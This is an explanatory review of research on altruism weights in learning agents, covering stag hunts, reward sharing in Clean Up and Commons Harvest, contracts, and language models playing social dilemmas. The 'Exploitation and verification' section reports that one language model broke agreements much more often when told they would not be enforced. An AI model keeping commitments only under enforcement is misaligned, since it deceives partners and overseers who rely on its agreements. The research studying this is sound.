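The designer of an artificial agent can write altruism into the agent's objective, whereas researchers can only infer a person's altruism from what she does. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. If its reward includes α times the other agents' rewards, it should learn to act like an altruist with weight α, though whether it does depends on how well it learns.

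### Early experiments with stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a designer who controls only one of two learning agents gains by making it altruistic. In their main game, each agent gets 2 if both hunt, a forager gets 1, and a lone hunter gets a lower payoff that they varied. If that payoff is −2, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt, but an altruist that values both agents' payoffs equally needs only 37.5 per cent. The altruist therefore hunts more often while both are learning, which gives its partner more reason to hunt too. In their simulations, making one agent altruistic helped almost as much as making both altruistic, and that agent earned more for itself in the long run.

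They also prove that both agents will learn to hunt if either has a high enough weight. In this game, however, no finite α is high enough. A forager gets 1 whether or not its partner hunts, so an agent that hunts alone lowers its own payoff without raising its partner's. In the simulations, altruism made hunting more likely but didn't guarantee it.

Results were mixed in groups of five. Making one agent altruistic could help a lot if that agent played with each of the others and they didn't play among themselves. When everyone played with everyone, even several altruists sometimes made little difference. The same was true when the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort, because an agent that works harder than the rest then lowers its own payoff without helping anyone.

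### Estimating the weight a long game requires

For a game with a few actions, we can calculate the selfishness level from the payoffs. In a game with thousands of steps, agents can cooperate to many different degrees, and nobody can list all their strategies. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* therefore estimates a related threshold by training agents. Each agent keeps a share k of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, this creates the same incentives as an altruism weight of

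α = (1 − k)/[(n − 1)k].

For example, if seven agents each keep 25 per cent, each of the other six receives 12.5 per cent, so α is 0.5.

The paper first trains selfish agents, then lowers k in steps, training them for 18 million moves at each step. The test is demanding because the agents have already learned selfish habits, so the weight must be high enough to move them out of a bad equilibrium. The estimate is the lowest weight at which total reward is not statistically worse than the best result.

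In two of the games, seven agents collect apples. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The table shows the average total reward over five runs, with k converted to α.

| Altruism weight α | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
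| 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

The paper puts the required weight between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. The difference between the games is uncertain. The paper counts a result as worse if its p-value is below 0.1, and the result for a weight of 0.4 in Clean Up has a p-value of 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would be the same for both games.

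Slightly lower weights also led to cooperation, though more slowly, when the agents had learned the game alone and had no selfish habits towards others.

Sharing rewards and caring about others create the same incentives but distribute the rewards differently. In one recorded run of Clean Up, an agent became a full-time cleaner, harvested nothing and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples. An altruist that put the same weight on others' rewards would also be willing to clean but end up with no apples.

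In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing didn't help. Selfish agents had settled on red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, although each would have gained by eating green ones, which reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later, when others eat the new ones. The agents learned about this delayed benefit only when the researchers added players gradually. Their poor results came from misjudging their own interests, so a low total reward doesn't prove that agents need more altruism.

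### Why full altruists may learn badly

Xu and colleagues extend their logarithmic version of welfare to long games. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected total reward plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected totals. An extra apple therefore counts about five times as much if it goes to an agent that expects 2 apples rather than 10.

Seven agents were trained in Clean Up. With α = 1, the logarithmic version produced about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for the ordinary sum. Under the ordinary sum, two agents harvested while the others cleaned or did nothing.

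In this game the ordinary sum is the number of apples, so maximizing it would have produced at least as many apples as the logarithmic version did. Training must therefore have fallen short of the maximum. The likely problem is that each agent receives reward for six other agents' apples whatever it does, which makes it hard to learn which of its own actions helped. The logarithmic version may reduce this problem by giving less weight to changes in the rewards of agents that already expect high rewards.

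Even with logarithms, agents with a weight of 0.7 collected the most apples in the main experiment, and full altruists collected the fewest. So a designer who cares only about total welfare might still do better by giving learning agents a weight below 1. The evidence is thin, because Xu and colleagues tested one game with plentiful apples and trained the agents for only 300,000 steps. Longer training might remove the difference.

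### Contracts that can't cover every situation

A designer could instead leave agents selfish and change the rules, for example with contracts and fines. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules alone can't always produce the best outcome. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left each month multiply by 1.5 or 2.5. If the lake starts full, fishers can take up to 33 tons in the first case and 60 in the second and it will still refill. A contract that can't refer to the growth rate must set the same limit for both. Huang and colleagues call a set of situations an incontractible cell if the contract can't distinguish them and no single combination of actions is best in all of them.

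The agents maximise u_i + sW. The main theorem is that when agents are selfish (s = 0), expected welfare falls short of the optimum under every available contract, even if they always reach the best equilibrium. Its key assumption is that every contract leaves some chance of a situation in which no optimal outcome is an equilibrium. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because the best equilibrium in such a situation can't be optimal. The theorem therefore adds little to its assumption, and the important question is when that assumption holds.

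An appendix gives two conditions, either of which guarantees the assumption in dilemmas where defecting is always best for a selfish player. The assumption holds if some defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, since any fine or reward must then be the same for both. It also holds if the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so a fine of 1 can't sustain mutual cooperation between selfish players.

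The fine would still help altruists. With it, a player who defects gains only 1 while the other player still loses 3, so the weight needed to sustain mutual cooperation falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A contract too weak to make selfish players cooperate can therefore work for players whose weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, who would not sustain cooperation without it.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high enough s makes an optimal outcome an equilibrium in every situation. One condition is that the agents know enough to identify that outcome. Altruism has the same problem as the contract if the fishers don't know how fast the fish will multiply.

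They call altruism safe because it never turns an optimal equilibrium into a non-equilibrium, which is true, but it can also create bad equilibria, as in Almeida's game. Their definition of a social dilemma requires that a player who switches to cooperation always raises W. This excludes Almeida's game and also congestion games, where altruism can raise the price of anarchy.

### Language models told to be selfish or altruistic

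Huang and colleagues tested five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. The models played Prisoner's Dilemmas and stag hunts presented as stories about business decisions, with the payoffs listed. Some versions added a choice between high and low effort, which contracts could not include.

We can add effort in the same way to the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. If both players cooperate with high effort, each gets 2.67. If one switches to low effort, she gets 3 and the other gets 2.17, so she gains 0.33 and the other loses 0.5. She needs a weight of 2/3 on the other's payoff to keep her from switching, the same weight that prevents defection. But the experiment didn't test any particular weight. The researchers told models to maximise either their own payoff or the group's total, or gave them no instruction about whose payoff to maximise.

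The models also played under three contract conditions: they had no contract, negotiated an unenforced agreement in ordinary language, or negotiated one that another model turned into code and a program enforced. The table shows how often both players made the choices that maximise W in the games with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to maximise the total |
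|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 17% | 94% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32% | 82% | 98% |

Enforced contracts got most selfish models to cooperate but did not get them to work hard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 82 per cent of the time but reached the best outcome only about 40 per cent of the time. Without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and altruistic models under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 16.

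Huang and colleagues conclude that altruism must be added deliberately. But models given no instruction to be altruistic or selfish reached the best outcome in more than 80 per cent of games when they had a contract, even an unenforced one. A sample prompt for the unenforced condition includes an instruction to honour the commitment, which may partly explain this result. Models with contracts fell far short of the best outcome mainly when they had been told to be selfish.

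The stag hunt results also look worse than they are, because the table counts the game's best selfish equilibrium as a failure, just like mutual defection. In that equilibrium, one player works hard and the other doesn't, and the loss in W is only 1/24 of the loss from mutual defection. Selfish models under enforced contracts earned 87 per cent as much in the stag hunt as altruistic models did without a contract, compared with 63 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

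In a second experiment, five agents fished from a shared lake for up to 12 months. The lake held 100 tons of fish, and in the simpler version the remaining fish doubled each month, so the agents could catch a total of 600 tons by taking 10 tons each per month. Averaged over all conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five altruistic ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fish stock last about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by only about 30 tons.

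Enforced contracts lowered the catch by about 28 tons in the simpler version, because the agents often set limits far below what the lake could support and seldom revised them. Altruistic agents had the right goal but made the same mistake. In one set of five runs with altruistic GPT-4o agents, the lake always survived, but in three of the runs each agent caught only about one ton at a time.

The fishing prompts also leave open whether the models cared about one another. An agent that catches 10 fish while the others catch 40 gets a reward of 10 under the selfish prompt and 50 under the altruistic one. A purely selfish agent that believed the altruistic prompt would therefore also try to maximise the group's catch. The experiment shows that models respond to a description of their reward, but it can't distinguish concern for others from a change in the game the models think they are playing.

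### Exploitation and verification

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit altruistic ones. In the fishing game, even one selfish agent could make the lake's fish stock collapse, and a lone selfish agent gained more than the others. They argue that altruistic agents therefore need a way to check whether other agents are altruistic, perhaps by inspecting each other's code before agreeing to cooperate.

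Watching how an agent behaves may not be enough, because an agent that cooperates under enforcement may behave differently without it. In a small test using simple games, Grok 4.1 Fast broke a fixed agreement in 4 per cent of its decisions when told in the prompt that the agreement would be enforced, and in 27 per cent when told that it wouldn't be. In the fishing game, the rates were 51 and 85 per cent.

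### Do language models respond to payoffs?

Huang and colleagues also estimated the value of s that best explains how each model played with no contract and no instruction to be selfish or altruistic. The estimate was close to zero for four of the models and at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, which corresponds to an altruism weight of about 0.8. This method assumes that models weigh the payoffs, so a model that ignored them and cooperated out of habit could also appear highly altruistic.

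Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o play three kinds of game with varying payoffs, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. In that game, GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time as first mover, compared with 30 per cent for people in an earlier experiment. People cooperated more when the payoff from cooperating was higher, but GPT-4o's choices hardly changed.

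With R = 45, P = 15, T = 90 and S = 10, no single altruism weight explains GPT-4o's choices. A second mover who returns cooperation gives up 45 so that the other player gains 35, which requires a weight of about 1.3. GPT-4o did this 90 per cent of the time. A second mover who cooperates after a defection gives up only 5 and the other player gains 75, so a weight of 0.07 would be enough, but GPT-4o did this only 2 per cent of the time. A rule of returning favours fits its behaviour better than a weighted sum. An estimated weight of 0.8 is therefore not enough to predict what GPT-4o would give up to help someone in a new game.

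GPT-4o also expected only 53 per cent of first movers to cooperate, far below its own rate. This could be consistent with altruism, since an altruist can believe that others are more selfish. Its weak response to payoffs is stronger evidence that it wasn't weighing costs and benefits. Two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game. Their choices were more consistent with maximising their own payoffs.

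Lu and colleagues described GPT-4o in its prompt as either self-interested or moral. It cooperated at high rates under both descriptions and didn't respond to payoffs as either type should. Huang and colleagues' more direct instruction to be selfish had a much larger effect, so the wording seems to matter. Their altruistic models did almost perfectly, but the task was easy because the prompt listed both players' payoffs. An agent that had to work out what benefits others could follow the same instruction and still harm them.

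### Training a model on a utility function

Lu and colleagues then made a selfish and a moral version of GPT-4o by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a small set of examples. Each version's set contained 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, along with the calculation that leads to the best choice in each. The moral version's utility gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. This partly Kantian utility puts no weight on other people's payoffs, but the study tests a method that designers could also use for altruism.

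The table shows how often each version cooperated when it played the Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards.

| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The selfish version learned to defect as second mover but always cooperated as first mover, often against its own interests. With the payoffs above, it predicted that second movers would cooperate 50 per cent of the time if it cooperated and 47 per cent if it defected. If those predictions were right, cooperating would earn it 27.5 on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training examples may have included too many games in which the first mover did best by cooperating.

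The moral version did respond to payoffs. When R was 45, it returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time. This makes sense for a Kantian, because if every first mover cooperated and every second mover defected, players would average 50, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. When R was 55, mutual cooperation was better by this standard, and the moral version always returned cooperation. But it should still have defected as second mover, given that its utility also counted self-interest and that it believed 90 per cent of first movers would cooperate.

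Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing firms. A partly Kantian firm that cares only about its own profit gives some weight to what it would earn if both firms charged its price. That profit is highest at the monopoly price, so the firm should charge more than a selfish one. But the moral version of the model charged less than the selfish version, and under a prompt that emphasised competition its prices fell below the competitive equilibrium. It may have learned to associate morality with low prices in general, rather than learning the utility function used to generate its training examples.
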